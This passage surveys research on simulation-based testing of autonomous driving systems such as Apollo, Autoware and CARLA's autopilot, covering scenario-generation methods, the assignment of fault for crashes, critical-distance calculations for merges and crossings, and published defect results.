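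Other researchers start the search from real crashes. Simulators cannot run the prose and sketches in crash reports, so these researchers use language models to translate them. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fills in a form from the report's summary and sketch. The form covers the weather, the time of day, the road, the vehicles' movements and the traffic rules broken. The model then checks the form against the report in response to a second prompt.

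A fixed template then turns the form into a Scenic program for a straight road, a curve, a crossroads or a T-junction. Exact values become ranges, such as 8–12 m/s for a speed of 10 m/s, so one report can produce thousands of test cases. Autoware drives the ego vehicle in CARLA while a monitor checks 11 California traffic rules.

The researchers sampled 100 cases from a US government database of 2,538 crashes. They compared the model's forms for 50 of these cases with handwritten ones and found that the model was 99% accurate overall. It made no errors on weather and roads. In the detailed results, its accuracy was 97% on vehicles and 98% on broken rules, but the abstract reverses these figures. The researchers generated 2,000 variations of each scenario and report that the runs consistently reproduced the violations in the original crashes. In six representative scenarios, the monitor listed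 13 violations, while two human assessors counted 13 and 11.

These results show that a cheap model can read crash reports accurately, but they are weaker evidence of how well Autoware drives. In one crash, a driver fell asleep, drifted over the centre line and hit an oncoming car. In another, a car's brakes failed and the simulation forced it into a T-junction. A faithful reconstruction of either crash contains a violation even if Autoware drives well, and the published counts do not separate Autoware's violations from those of the scripted car. If a report does not give the other car's direction, the reconstruction software assumes it was oncoming, which is the riskiest choice.

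Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that crash reports help a search find its first collision sooner but don't help it find more types of collision in the long run. They compared their own method, which started from random traffic, with Legend, an earlier tool that uses a language model to build scenarios from accident reports. Legend needed an average of 11 runs to find Apollo's first collision, compared with 20 for their method. Across 1,600 runs, however, Legend found 11 types of collision and their method found 13.

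*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a language model to turn traffic laws into starting scenarios for a search on Apollo. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Gu, Koufos and colleagues use one to propose driving situations with fog, rain or darkness, and run each with and without the resulting perception errors. When the parts of their tool shared results, failures per 100 scenarios rose from 14 to 52 on a simulated motorway but fell from 58 to 52 on a roundabout. The driver was a simple rule-based program in a basic simulator, so it is unclear whether Autoware would show the same pattern.

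### One fault, many crashes

A search tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly because it keeps returning to scenarios like those that have already caused one. Chen and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer against Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two NPC vehicles. In 1,600 runs it produced an average of 302 collisions, but of only five types. Their own method produced almost the same number of collisions, 310, but of 11 types.

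AV-Fuzzer gets stuck on similar scenarios because it rewards small distances between vehicles. Once it has found one near miss, slight variations of that near miss score better than anything new. Chen and colleagues first search for *conflicts*, in which two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other, and keep the scenario with the most conflicts. They then alter the NPC vehicles' speeds to turn the conflicts into collisions.

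Even the number of collision types can differ from the number of bugs. Chen and colleagues sort collisions by how the cars moved, and two different movements may have the same cause in the code. Kim and colleagues traced each DriveFuzz failure to its cause by replaying the recording, which is more informative but slow. *BehAVExplor* searches for varied behaviour by the ego vehicle, partly to reduce the work of analysing redundant failures.

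*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) removes duplicates automatically by grouping runs with similar violations. It found 1,146 unique violations by Apollo, while AV-Fuzzer found 7 and AutoFuzz, another earlier tool, found 37. The gap is partly because SCENORITA also counts hard braking and fast acceleration that would make passengers uncomfortable, which the older tools do not look for.

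*SimADFuzz* (2024) reports that its tool found 27 more violations than DriveFuzz and 32 more than AV-Fuzzer when testing InterFuser, a driving system that had ranked second on CARLA's Leaderboard. A higher count is useful to a developer only if it includes new failures that the driving software caused.

### Crashes caused by the script

Li and colleagues (2025) use the term *false rejection* for a test result that attributes a crash to an autopilot that could not have avoided it. They collected three counts of crashes caused by NPC vehicles. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) reported the count for AV-Fuzzer in *DiaVio*, and Lin and colleagues (2024) reported the count for DriveFuzz in a paper on a rival tool, TM-fuzzer. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the third count in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, for a method that places NPC vehicles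 at random and moves them at constant speed.

| Test method | Accidents | Caused by NPC vehicles | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) | Lu and colleagues |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) | Lin and colleagues |
| Random positions, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) | Huai and colleagues |

All three original papers present a tool meant to improve on existing ones, so the researchers had a reason to look for this problem. Different people made the judgements, so the rates should not be ranked against each other, but the share is large in every case. Li and colleagues also cite a method that trains NPC vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which between 5.9% and 36.7% of accidents were not attributable to the ego vehicle, and tests based on CARLA's Leaderboard, in which the figure was about a quarter.

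The result for constant speeds occurs because a car that never brakes will drive into the back of an ego vehicle that has stopped at a red light. In the worked example above, the NPC vehicle in test case F also crosses the junction without reacting to other traffic. If it has priority, the ego vehicle should have given way, but if the ego vehicle has priority, the scripted NPC vehicle is at fault.

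However, these counts cover only who caused a crash, not whether it could have been avoided. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when car B moves in ahead of it at 20 m/s. If an attentive driver in the ego vehicle started to brake after 1 second, at 7 m/s², the gap would shrink by 5 metres before the braking began and by another 5² ÷ (2 × 7) = 1.8 metres before the speeds matched. This driver would avoid the crash with about 5 metres to spare if the gap were 12 metres, but could not avoid it if the gap were 5 metres.

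Car B may well be to blame in both cases. But an attentive driver could avoid crashing after a 12-metre cut-in, so the autopilot has failed if it crashes. Some of the 151 AV-Fuzzer accidents may be like this, so there could be fewer false rejections than the table suggests.

Sorting crashes by hand takes a lot of work. *DiaVio* tries to automate it by using a language model, fine-tuned on real accident reports, to identify whether the software under test caused a violation and what kind it was. The alternative is to design tests that produce fewer disputed crashes. *DynNPC* (2024), for example, generates the NPC vehicles' behaviour dynamically to try to find more violations that the driving software causes.

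### Fairer traffic

One solution is to let copies of the software under test drive every car, as in DoppelTest, the tool from Huai, Chen and colleagues. At least one copy must then be responsible for any violation, as in Li and colleagues' junction crashes.

The simulator can also be at fault. In the DriveFuzz tests, a car hit a building because CARLA failed to apply Autoware's commands to steer away. A bigger limitation is that DoppelTest's traffic consists entirely of cars that drive like the one under test. If the software never cuts in sharply, DoppelTest can't show how it responds to a driver who does.

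Li and colleagues (2025) prefer to keep scripted cars but give them priority. In their *adverse scenarios*, the ego vehicle always has to give way, and the other cars simply follow the rules of the road. An NPC vehicle on the main road does not need to respond to the ego vehicle, so the tester can fix its movements in advance. If the two collide, the ego vehicle should have waited. (One sentence in the paper says that the ego vehicle should have priority over NPC vehicles, but this contradicts the rest of the argument and is probably a slip.)

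Adverse scenarios make it much easier to assign responsibility, but they leave out cases where the ego vehicle is on the main road and another vehicle pulls out. The tester must also check that the ego vehicle starts with enough room to stop.

SCENORITA takes a looser approach. Its traffic must obey the law and give the ego vehicle time to react, with limits on time, speed and position taken from official sources. Its stated aim was to find as many violations as possible, not to judge precisely which were avoidable. Chen and colleagues build a simple fault rule into the search itself. If the ego vehicle is ahead of an NPC vehicle in the same lane, they do not change the NPC vehicle's speed to cause a collision, because the NPC vehicle would probably be at fault.

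Such rules still leave doubtful cases. In one of the collision types that Chen and colleagues attribute to Apollo, an NPC vehicle starts to change lanes, then moves back, and Apollo doesn't slow down in time. A human driver might also have misjudged the manoeuvre.

### Comparison with a reference driver

A *reference driver* is a model of how a competent driver would respond, like the attentive driver in the cut-in example. If the reference driver avoids a crash that the autopilot has, the tester attributes the crash to the autopilot. If the reference driver also crashes, the tester discards the case or records it separately.

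The guidance for UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, models a competent and careful human driver with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. It uses this model to separate cut-ins that a system should handle from those it cannot be expected to. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has a reference model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

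Recorded traffic can provide a reference without a model. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) takes videos of situations that people drove through without an accident and recreates them for Apollo. If Apollo commits a violation, the situation is hard to call impossible, since a human has already handled it. The comparison is inexact because the other drivers in the video were reacting to that human and might have reacted differently to Apollo.

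Li and colleagues (2025) object that a good reference driver can be as hard to build as an autopilot. If the reference driver is too weak, it will fail tests that a good autopilot should pass, and testers will wrongly discard those tests. A reference driver based on human reaction times has this problem even if it models humans perfectly, because software can react faster. Testers can use it to show that an autopilot is worse than a careful person, but they will excuse some crashes that a better autopilot would avoid.

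### Drivers who break the rules

All of this could make testing too lenient. Real drivers run red lights, cut in and fail to look, so a car that is safe only when other drivers obey the law is not safe enough for the road.

Four of the 30 autopilot bugs that DriveFuzz found, two in Autoware and two in the Behavior Agent, concern vehicles that approach from the side or from behind. Autoware's lidar covers the full circle and detected these vehicles. But the planners of both programs accounted only for what was in front, so the ego vehicle did not steer or accelerate out of the way. The other vehicles caused these crashes, but a tester who discarded them all for that reason would not have noticed that the planners lacked a way to avoid such vehicles.

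Kim and colleagues kept such crashes because they treat the bugs as security weaknesses and imagine an attacker who drives at the ego vehicle on purpose. It doesn't matter for that kind of test that the attacker is breaking the law.

Li and colleagues (2025) limit ordinary safety testing to *nominal conditions*, in which other road users obey the rules and the vehicle has no mechanical faults. They think other conditions need separate methods. This limit is defensible if someone does the separate tests. Otherwise a developer could present a clean record under nominal conditions as a general safety result.

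The objection about real drivers is a reason to include rule-breakers in the tests, but not to count every resulting crash against the software. Autoware should get out of the way if the next lane is empty and it has time, but it can do nothing if it is boxed in at a red light. The crash rate in such tests also doesn't indicate the crash rate on a road, because some of DriveFuzz's vehicles ignore everything between them and their destination, and few real drivers do that.

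A fair test report would therefore give two sets of results, one for traffic that obeys the rules and one for traffic that does not. In both, a crash should count only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it. When scenarios come from a search, testers usually have to determine whether the crash was avoidable after it happens, by hand or with a reference driver. For some simple manoeuvres, Li and colleagues calculate before the test whether the car can avoid a crash, based on its own braking and acceleration.

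## Calculating the hardest scenario a car can still pass

For their 2024 tests, Li and colleagues calculated the starting positions that give the ego vehicle just enough room to go first. Their tool, *CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), named after *critical configuration testing*, tests the autopilot at and around those positions. Copies of the autopilot drive all the moving cars, and each car has a safe way to act. The researchers argue that any violation is therefore a defect in the autopilot.

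The calculation uses three distances: x_e from the ego vehicle to the critical zone, x_a from the arriving vehicle to the zone, and x_f from the far side of the zone to the front vehicle. It also uses the ego vehicle's starting speed, v_e, and the speed limit on the arriving vehicle's road, v_l.

### Describing the car with three functions

Instead of modelling the engine, tyres and brakes, Li and colleagues describe a car with three functions:

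- **B(v)** is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a stop.
- **AT(v, x)** is the time it needs to cover x metres while accelerating from speed v.
- **AV(v, x)** is the speed it has reached after those x metres.

For Apollo, all three follow from limits set in the software. It brakes at up to 6 m/s², and it also limits *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration or braking changes. Braking can build up by 4 m/s² each second and ease off by 2 m/s² each second. From 10 m/s, the braking therefore rises for 1.3 seconds to a peak of 5.2 m/s², then eases off for 2.6 seconds until the car stands still. The car covers 11.5 metres in the first phase and 5.7 in the second, which makes B(10) about 17.2 metres. The published table gives 17.3:

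| Starting speed | Braking distance | After accelerating for 10 m | After accelerating for 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 1.7 s, 6.9 m/s | 2.9 s, 9.2 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 1.0 s, 10.6 m/s | 1.8 s, 12.1 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 0.7 s, 15.3 m/s | 1.3 s, 16.1 m/s |

For CARLA's autopilot, the researchers found B(v) with the obstacle test described earlier. To measure acceleration, they put the car on an empty road with a speed limit above its current speed and recorded the time and distance it took to reach the limit. They adjusted the limit until the distance equaled x.

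Both approaches describe how the software drives, and the vehicle may be capable of much more. A car braking at a steady 7 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in 7.1 metres, less than half of Apollo's distance. An autopilot that brakes gently therefore gets a longer B(v) and more room in its tests. The hardest scenario this method finds is specific to that software and its current settings.

### The conditions for a merge

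Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a main road on a side road with a yield sign. It can hold back safely if it is able to stop before the merging point:

B(v_e) ≤ x_e

In the tests, the ego vehicle starts at its stopping distance, so x_e = B(v_e).

Going first is safe only if neither of the other cars is too close. The condition for the arriving vehicle takes three steps:

1. At full acceleration, the ego vehicle reaches the merging point after AT(v_e, x_e) seconds.
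2. In that time, an arriving vehicle at the speed limit covers v_l · AT(v_e, x_e) metres.
3. The distance it has left must be at least B(v_l), so that it can stop behind the ego vehicle if necessary.

Together, these give:

B(v_l) + v_l · AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a

The ego vehicle must also avoid the front vehicle, which in the worst case is stationary. It reaches the merging point at a speed of AV(v_e, x_e) and has to be able to stop from there:

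B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f

The smallest x_a and x_f that satisfy these conditions are the *critical distances*.

### A worked example with Apollo

Let Apollo approach an 80 km/h road at 10 m/s. Its braking distance puts it 17.3 metres from the merging point. That is 73% of the way from 10 to 20 metres, so interpolating between the table's columns gives the time and speed at the merging point:

- AT(10, 17.3) ≈ 1.0 + 0.73 × 0.8 = 1.58 s
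- AV(10, 17.3) ≈ 10.6 + 0.73 × 1.5 = 11.7 m/s

The arriving vehicle travels at 22.2 m/s and covers 35.2 metres in that time. Li and colleagues' table of braking distances stops at 20 m/s, but their test from a standstill supplies the missing value. In that test x_e is zero, so the acceleration time is zero too, and the critical x_a of 59.5 metres is simply B(v_l). The critical distances at 10 m/s are then:

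- x_a ≈ 59.5 + 35.2 = 94.7 m
- x_f ≈ B(11.7) ≈ 17.3 + (1.7 ÷ 5) × 14.4 = 22.2 m

The published values are 95.1 and 21.8 metres. Calculating directly from Apollo's acceleration and jerk limits gives the same values, so the small differences come from linear interpolation between the table's entries.

The test is adapted to each autopilot. Autoware accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², half of Apollo's limit, but it starts closer to the main road, at 14.8 metres. Its critical distances at the same speed are 91.6 and 16.9 metres. The distances can be very short for slow software. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that InterFuser never drove faster than 5 m/s. When it merges at 4 m/s, with another InterFuser car arriving, the critical x_a is 4.2 metres. They warn that such low speeds can hide flaws that would appear at higher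 speeds.

### Lane changes, crossings and traffic lights

The same reasoning covers the other three manoeuvres, with some changes:

| Manoeuvre | Condition for the arriving vehicle | Condition for the front vehicle | Critical x_a and x_f for Apollo at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | B(v_l) + v_l · AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a | B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f | 95.1 m, 21.8 m |
| Lane change | B(v_l) + v_l · x_e/v_e ≤ x_a | B(v_e) ≤ x_f | 89.6 m, 17.2 m |
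| Crossing with a yield sign | v_l · AT(v_e, x_e + 24) ≤ x_a | B(AV(v_e, x_e + 24)) ≤ x_f | 73.9 m, 32.2 m |
| Crossing with traffic lights | None | B(AV(v_e, x_e + 24)) ≤ x_f | No x_a, 32.2 m |

In the lane change, the ego vehicle keeps its speed and needs 13.5 metres to reach the other lane. To wait safely, it must be able to stop behind the car ahead in its own lane. A slower ego vehicle needs a larger gap behind it because it takes longer to change lanes. Apollo's critical x_a is 119.6 metres at 5 m/s and 74.5 metres at 20 m/s.

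At a crossing, the ego vehicle has to drive through the whole 24-metre zone. It is then out of the arriving vehicle's path, so the arriving vehicle needs no room to brake and the B(v_l) term disappears. Apollo can therefore go first with less room than in a merge, although it has further to drive.

Traffic lights replace the arriving vehicle with two deadlines. The light turns yellow as the test begins, so the ego vehicle has 3 seconds to enter the zone and 2 more, while every light is red, to leave it:

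- AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ 3
- AT(v_e, x_e + 24) ≤ 3 + 2

At 10 m/s, Apollo needs 1.6 seconds to enter the zone and 3.3 seconds to leave it, so it can go if the road beyond is clear. From a standstill at the edge of the zone, it needs about 5.4 seconds to cross, which is unsafe however much room there is on the far side, so it has to wait.

### Why the 2025 paper drops the braking term

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues (2025) give a shorter condition for merging:

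AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a/v_l

This is the earlier condition without B(v_l), and it reduces Apollo's critical x_a at 10 m/s from 95 metres to about 35. The paper does not explain the change, but it follows from a different set-up. In 2024, an autopilot drove the arriving vehicle, which needed room to brake. In the 2025 analysis, the arriving vehicle keeps a fixed speed. The ego vehicle only has to reach the merging point first, and the run ends once it has left the critical zone.

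The shorter condition is too weak for a merge. With x_a at 35 metres, the arriving vehicle reaches the merging point at 80 km/h at the same moment as Apollo reaches it at 42 km/h. Even with a clear road ahead, Apollo would need several seconds at its maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² to match the other car's speed, and the gap would shrink by about 28 metres in that time. An arriving vehicle that never brakes would therefore have to start about 63 metres away, plus the length of a car. If a stationary front vehicle then forces Apollo to stop, the arriving vehicle has to stop too, and only the longer condition guarantees enough room for that. Li and colleagues' study of end-to-end autopilots, also from 2025, keeps the braking term for merges and omits it for crossings.

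### Which test is harder?

Intuitively, a test gets harder as the other cars leave less room. Li and colleagues (2025) make this precise by comparing the safe responses that two tests allow. Test A is at least as critical as test B if every way of driving that is safe in A is also safe in B:

Safe(A) ⊆ Safe(B)

This is only a partial order, since some pairs of tests cannot be ranked. Suppose Apollo approaches at 10 m/s in two tests. In test A, the arriving vehicle is 96 metres away and the front vehicle is 40 metres beyond the merging point. In test B, those distances are 120 metres and 18 metres. Apollo can go first in A only by accelerating hard. In B, accelerating hard would leave it unable to stop in time, but it could merge at a steady 10 m/s.

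The order explains why the calculations assume that the arriving vehicle is fast and the front vehicle is stationary. If the arriving vehicle in a test obeys the speed limit, a replacement that starts in the same place and drives at the limit throughout is never further from the merging point than the original at the same moment. An ego vehicle that can merge safely ahead of the replacement could therefore also merge safely ahead of the original. Similarly, an ego vehicle that can stop behind a stationary front vehicle could also stop behind one that was moving away.

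Li and colleagues state this for all safe responses, but it holds only when the ego vehicle goes first or stays put, because a faster vehicle also gets out of the way sooner. From 95 metres, a car at 80 km/h reaches the merging point after 4.3 seconds and one at 40 km/h after 8.6 seconds. An ego vehicle that pulls out after 8.6 seconds is well behind the first car but collides with the second. The fixed worst case therefore tests the decision to go first much better than it tests the timing of a car that gives way.

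The calculated pair of distances is also only one of several limits. The 2025 paper treats both distances as minimum values for safe progress, but a car can accept less room ahead by accelerating less. If Apollo merges at a steady 10 m/s, it needs only 17.3 metres beyond the merging point instead of 21.8, but the arriving vehicle has to be 97.9 metres away instead of 95.1. The 2024 paper allows for this and draws the safe region as several overlapping rectangles, each with its own corner. It also notes that going first can be safe when the arriving vehicle is closer than the calculated distance, if that vehicle slows down early.

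### Searching around the critical distances

Since the critical distances are estimates, Li and colleagues test a grid of values around them. They use four starting speeds for merges, lane changes and yield signs, and five for traffic lights. For each speed, they vary x_a and x_f from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, treating anything further away as harmless. At traffic lights, they vary only x_f. In merges and lane changes, they leave out cases where x_a + x_f is less than B(v_l), because the arriving vehicle could not stop behind the front vehicle.

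The test generator then adds finer steps wherever the verdict changes from caution to progress. In the merge at 10 m/s, Apollo held back when the arriving vehicle was 80 metres away and usually went first when it was 120 metres away. Extra tests at 100, 105 and 110 metres showed that the change came between 100 and 105 metres, slightly above the calculated 95.1. This method saves many runs, but it misses cases where the verdict changes and then changes back between two coarse steps.

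A failure still counts if the critical distance is inexact, because the ego vehicle could have waited. This matters most in merges from a standstill, where the formula treats Apollo as already at the merging point and so allows no time for it to pull out. Apollo actually takes 3.7 seconds to cover its first 10 metres, in which time the arriving vehicle covers 82 metres. The calculated distance of 59.5 metres is therefore too short for a safe merge, but an autopilot that pulls out and crashes has still made a mistake.

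The starting position of a moving car deserves more scrutiny because the braking distances calculated from the software include no reaction time. If Apollo starts at 10 m/s and begins to brake a tenth of a second late, it overshoots by a metre. Apollo stopped safely in the merging tests, so this was probably not a serious problem there.

### Tests that are too easy

A test can also be so easy that a pass means little, a problem that Li and colleagues (2025) call *false acceptance*. In the earlier merging example, two equally fast cars collide only if their starting distances differ by at most 10 metres. If a tester draws both distances at random from 0 to 320 metres, a car that ignores all traffic passes about 94% of the tests.

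Tests with traffic lights have the same problem. If a car reaches a green light and can cross without changing speed, the tester cannot tell whether it detected the light.

To avoid such tests, the 2025 paper sets an upper limit on x_a. An ego vehicle that keeps its speed reaches the merging point after x_e/v_e seconds, so a test is irrelevant to the decision to go first if the arriving vehicle needs at least that long:

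x_a ≥ v_l · x_e/v_e

For Apollo at 10 m/s, the limit is 38.4 metres, while the shortest distance at which it can go first under the 2025 condition is about 35 metres. The range of starting positions between an impossible merge and an effortless one is therefore only about 3 metres. Adding the braking term moves both limits by 59.5 metres but does not change the width of this range, so a search with 5-metre steps can miss it.

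By this standard, most of the successful merges at 10 m/s in the 2024 tests were irrelevant, because Apollo could have made them at constant speed. The tests with shorter distances are more demanding, since the car has to brake to pass. The easy tests can still expose an autopilot that crashes or fails to move even with plenty of room.

### From single manoeuvres to a whole route

Li and colleagues test each manoeuvre separately, although a journey involves many junctions. They justify this with a proof by Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, that an autopilot made of safe parts can be safe on any route. The proof divides driving into three situations: following a road, merging, and crossing. A lane change counts as a merge, and overtaking is two merges with straight driving between them. Each situation has its own driving policy,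 which must leave the car in a state that the next policy can handle.

The main requirement is that the car can always slow down in time for whatever comes next. In one of Bozga and Sifakis's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h for 40 metres and 50 km/h for the next 100, after which the car must stop. With braking of 3.4 m/s², a car that starts at 60 km/h can obey all three limits. One that starts at 90 km/h is within the first limit but cannot slow to 50 km/h within the first 40 metres. In the Apollo merge, the car meets the requirement with no margin, joining the main road at 11.7 m/s with just enough room to stop behind the front vehicle.

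The proof assumes that a separate perception module supplies a correct picture of the surroundings. To allow for a limited view, it requires that when the main road looks empty, the car act as if another were approaching at the speed limit from just beyond the visible stretch. With a view of 60 metres, Apollo could not safely merge at 10 m/s, because it would need to see 95 metres. Li and colleagues' tests give the autopilot true positions, so they do not check whether it takes this precaution. In Ito and Azumi's tests, Autoware had collisions at hidden junctions, which suggests that it sometimes does not take the precaution.

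The formulas also assume that only the nearest cars matter. Bozga and Sifakis allow for one arriving vehicle from each joining road, but Li and colleagues' tests include only one in total, even though traffic at a crossing can come from both sides. In theory, a car further back in the same lane should not affect the decision to go first, but it did for LMDrive, an end-to-end autopilot built on a language model. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when Li and colleagues added another at 45 metres. Waiting was safe, but a test with one arriving vehicle would not have predicted it. The formulas also leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

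The other drivers must also obey the rules. If the arriving vehicle in the Apollo example drives at 100 km/h on the 80 km/h road, the critical x_a rises from 95 to about 131 metres. An autopilot that pulls out when this vehicle is 100 metres away makes the correct decision by the test's standard, but the speeding car could not stop in time if it had to.

Even if all these assumptions hold, Bozga and Sifakis's proof covers only autopilots built from their own driving policies. Apollo and Autoware are built differently, and nobody has shown that they meet the conditions for passing from one situation to the next. If either fails a merge, it is unsafe on any route that includes such a merge. But an autopilot that passed every merge and crossing separately could still fail on a route that combined them, for instance by leaving one junction too fast for the next.

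## What the verdicts showed for four open autopilots

In their 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues ran 14,506 test cases and recorded a defect in 3,962 of them, or 27.31%. The tests covered merges, lane changes, crossings with a yield sign and crossings with traffic lights. They tested Apollo 8.0, Autoware Universe 1.0 and the autopilots from CARLA 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3.

These versions are old, and the counts may not hold for newer ones. Li and colleagues published their maps, bridge and configured autopilots, so other researchers can repeat the tests or adapt them to a later version.

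### Defects by situation

Each cell gives the number of runs with a defect, out of the number of tests:

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 8 of 1,002 (0.8%) | 176 of 979 (18.0%) | 102 of 1,137 (9.0%) | 495 of 1,569 (31.5%) |
| Lane change | 894 of 2,688 (33.3%) | 0 of 381 | 209 of 1,191 (17.5%) | 179 of 1,707 (10.5%) |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 500 of 903 (55.4%) | 329 of 849 (38.8%) | 432 of 910 (47.5%) | 558 of 960 (58.1%) |
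| Crossing with traffic lights | 17 of 61 (27.9%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 0 of 56 | 53 of 53 (100%) |
| **All tests** | 1,419 of 4,654 (30.5%) | 515 of 2,269 (22.7%) | 743 of 3,294 (22.6%) | 1,285 of 4,289 (30.0%) |
| **Collisions among these defects** | 23 | 184 | 395 | 803 |

Apollo and LGSVL had almost the same overall defect rate, but LGSVL had 35 times as many collisions. Most of Apollo's defects were of other kinds. In lane changes, Apollo's software failed 667 times and it blocked the arriving vehicle 212 times. At yield signs, it broke a safety property 500 times without a collision.

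The other three autopilots also broke properties at yield signs far more often than they crashed there. Autoware had 321 violations and 8 collisions, CARLA 348 and 84, and LGSVL 429 and 129. In 1,061 of the 1,819 defective runs at yield signs, the ego vehicle gave way, but from inside the 24-metre critical zone. Some of these runs would look like ordinary driving to a bystander, since people often edge into a junction before they stop, but in others the ego vehicle stopped where it was in the way.

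### Pulling out as the other car arrives

All the defects in merges were collisions. Autoware had 11 from a standstill, none at 5 m/s, 48 at 10 m/s and 117 at 15 m/s. Most of those at the two higher speeds were the cases described earlier, in which it slowed down or stopped while merging.

The collisions from a standstill are stranger. In one test, Autoware waits at the edge of an 80 km/h road while the arriving vehicle is still 205 metres away. The table compares what Autoware did with what would have happened if it had left immediately. The times assume that the arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit, and the last column is based on Autoware's acceleration limit of 1 m/s², which it takes a second to reach.

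| Second | Arriving vehicle's distance from the merging point | What Autoware did | Distance covered if it had left at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205 m | Waited | 0 m |
| 2 | 161 m | Waited | 1 m |
| 4 | 116 m | Waited | 6 m |
| 6 | 72 m | Waited | 15 m |
| 8 | 27 m | Waited | 28 m |
| 9.2 | 0 m | Pulled out and hit the side of the other car | 38 m |

Autoware pulled out at almost the only moment when doing so was certain to cause a collision. If it had left at once, it would have been doing almost 9 m/s by the time the other car reached the merging point, and the driver behind could have matched its speed by braking at less than 3 m/s². If it had waited another half-second, the other car would have gone past.

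Autoware let the arriving vehicle pass when it started 200 metres away, the next test ended in a crash, and in the third, at 210 metres, Autoware merged safely. A car at 80 km/h covers those 10 metres in less than half a second, so the extra distance alone cannot explain the different results. Autoware may have set off much earlier in the 210-metre test, or the arriving vehicle may have slowed down for it. The published verdicts don't show which explanation is right.

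Apollo made the same mistake from a standstill when the arriving vehicle was 90 metres away. This accounts for all eight of its merging collisions.

### Stopping on the wrong side of the line

LGSVL failed all 53 traffic-light tests. In the 40 tests with starting speeds up to 15 m/s, it braked for a yellow light and stopped inside the junction.

The way the test begins contributes to this. The ego vehicle starts at exactly its stopping distance, and its light is green for one simulator tick before turning yellow. LGSVL accelerates on the green and brakes on the yellow, but by then it is too close to stop.

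LGSVL's code defines its braking with the equation dv/dt = −4v, which gives a stopping distance in metres of a quarter of the speed in metres per second. The table works through the test at 10 m/s, assuming that a tick lasts a tenth of a second:

| Time | Ego vehicle's light | Side light | Position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Green | Red | 2.5 m before the zone at 10 m/s, starting to accelerate |
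| 0.1 s | Yellow | Red | 1.4 m before the zone at 11.2 m/s, starting to brake; it needs 2.8 m to stop |
| 0.3 s | Yellow | Red | Enters the zone |
| 2 s | Yellow | Red | At rest 1.4 m inside the zone, which breaks p2 |
| 3.1 s | Red | Red | Still at rest |
| 5.1 s | Red | Green | Still inside the zone, which breaks p4 |

The failure verdict is fair, because LGSVL could have kept going safely. At a steady 11.2 m/s, it would have left the junction after 2.4 seconds, well before the side light turned green. Instead, it braked when it could no longer stop before the line. But the 40 failures are the same failure repeated, since under the same assumptions the car could have stopped in time in all 40 if it had started 2 metres further back.

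At 20 m/s, LGSVL also stopped in the junction but then drove on. In three of those 13 tests, it was still in the junction when the side light turned green. If the detailed results are right and the summary table's label for the other 40 tests is the misprint described earlier, LGSVL broke p4 in 43 tests rather than three.

Apollo and Autoware drove into junctions that they could not clear in time. Apollo did this in all nine tests from a standstill, while Autoware waited. At 10 m/s and above, both sometimes followed a slow or stationary vehicle into the junction and were still inside when the side road's light changed. At 20 m/s, the vehicle ahead could delay them so much that they entered on red. Li and colleagues conclude that Apollo's planner does not account for the length of the yellow and all-red phases.

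CARLA's autopilot had no defects at the lights. It crossed safely in 24 tests and held back in the other 32, including every test at 10 m/s or more. Li and colleagues attribute its clean record to over-caution, because it could have crossed in most of those tests. That judgement is harsh for a yellow light, since many countries require drivers to stop on yellow if they can do so safely, and the car always started these tests with just enough room to stop.

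### Lane changes that never start or never finish

Autoware did not change lanes in any of its 381 tests, and Li and colleagues traced this to two parts of its lane-change policy. While moving, Autoware plans to cross into the next lane at such a shallow angle that it would hit the car in front, even if that car were 54 metres ahead. It also plans a sharper turn only after slowing to a stop.

Second, Autoware demands a very large gap to the arriving vehicle. With v_a as that vehicle's speed and v_e as its own, the gap in metres has to be at least

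3·v_a + v_a²/2 − v_e²/2

The first term is the distance that the arriving vehicle covers in 3 seconds. The second is its braking distance if it brakes at only 1 m/s², a fifth of the rate Autoware can achieve. For an arriving vehicle at 22.2 m/s and an ego vehicle that has stopped, the formula gives 66.6 + 246.4 − 0 = 313 metres. With braking at 5 m/s², it would give 116 metres. Autoware did not move over even at the largest distance tested, 320 metres, which is slightly more than the formula requires, so the formula may not fully explain its behaviour.

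CARLA's autopilot had two opposite problems. At 15 and 20 m/s it never changed lanes, even with a stationary vehicle ahead. At 5 and 10 m/s it was reckless, and all 209 of its lane-change collisions happened at these speeds. At 5 m/s, it began to pull out when the arriving vehicle was only about 20 metres behind, although the critical distance is 91.6 metres. (The paper's discussion gives 31.5 metres, which is the value for a merge from a standstill.)

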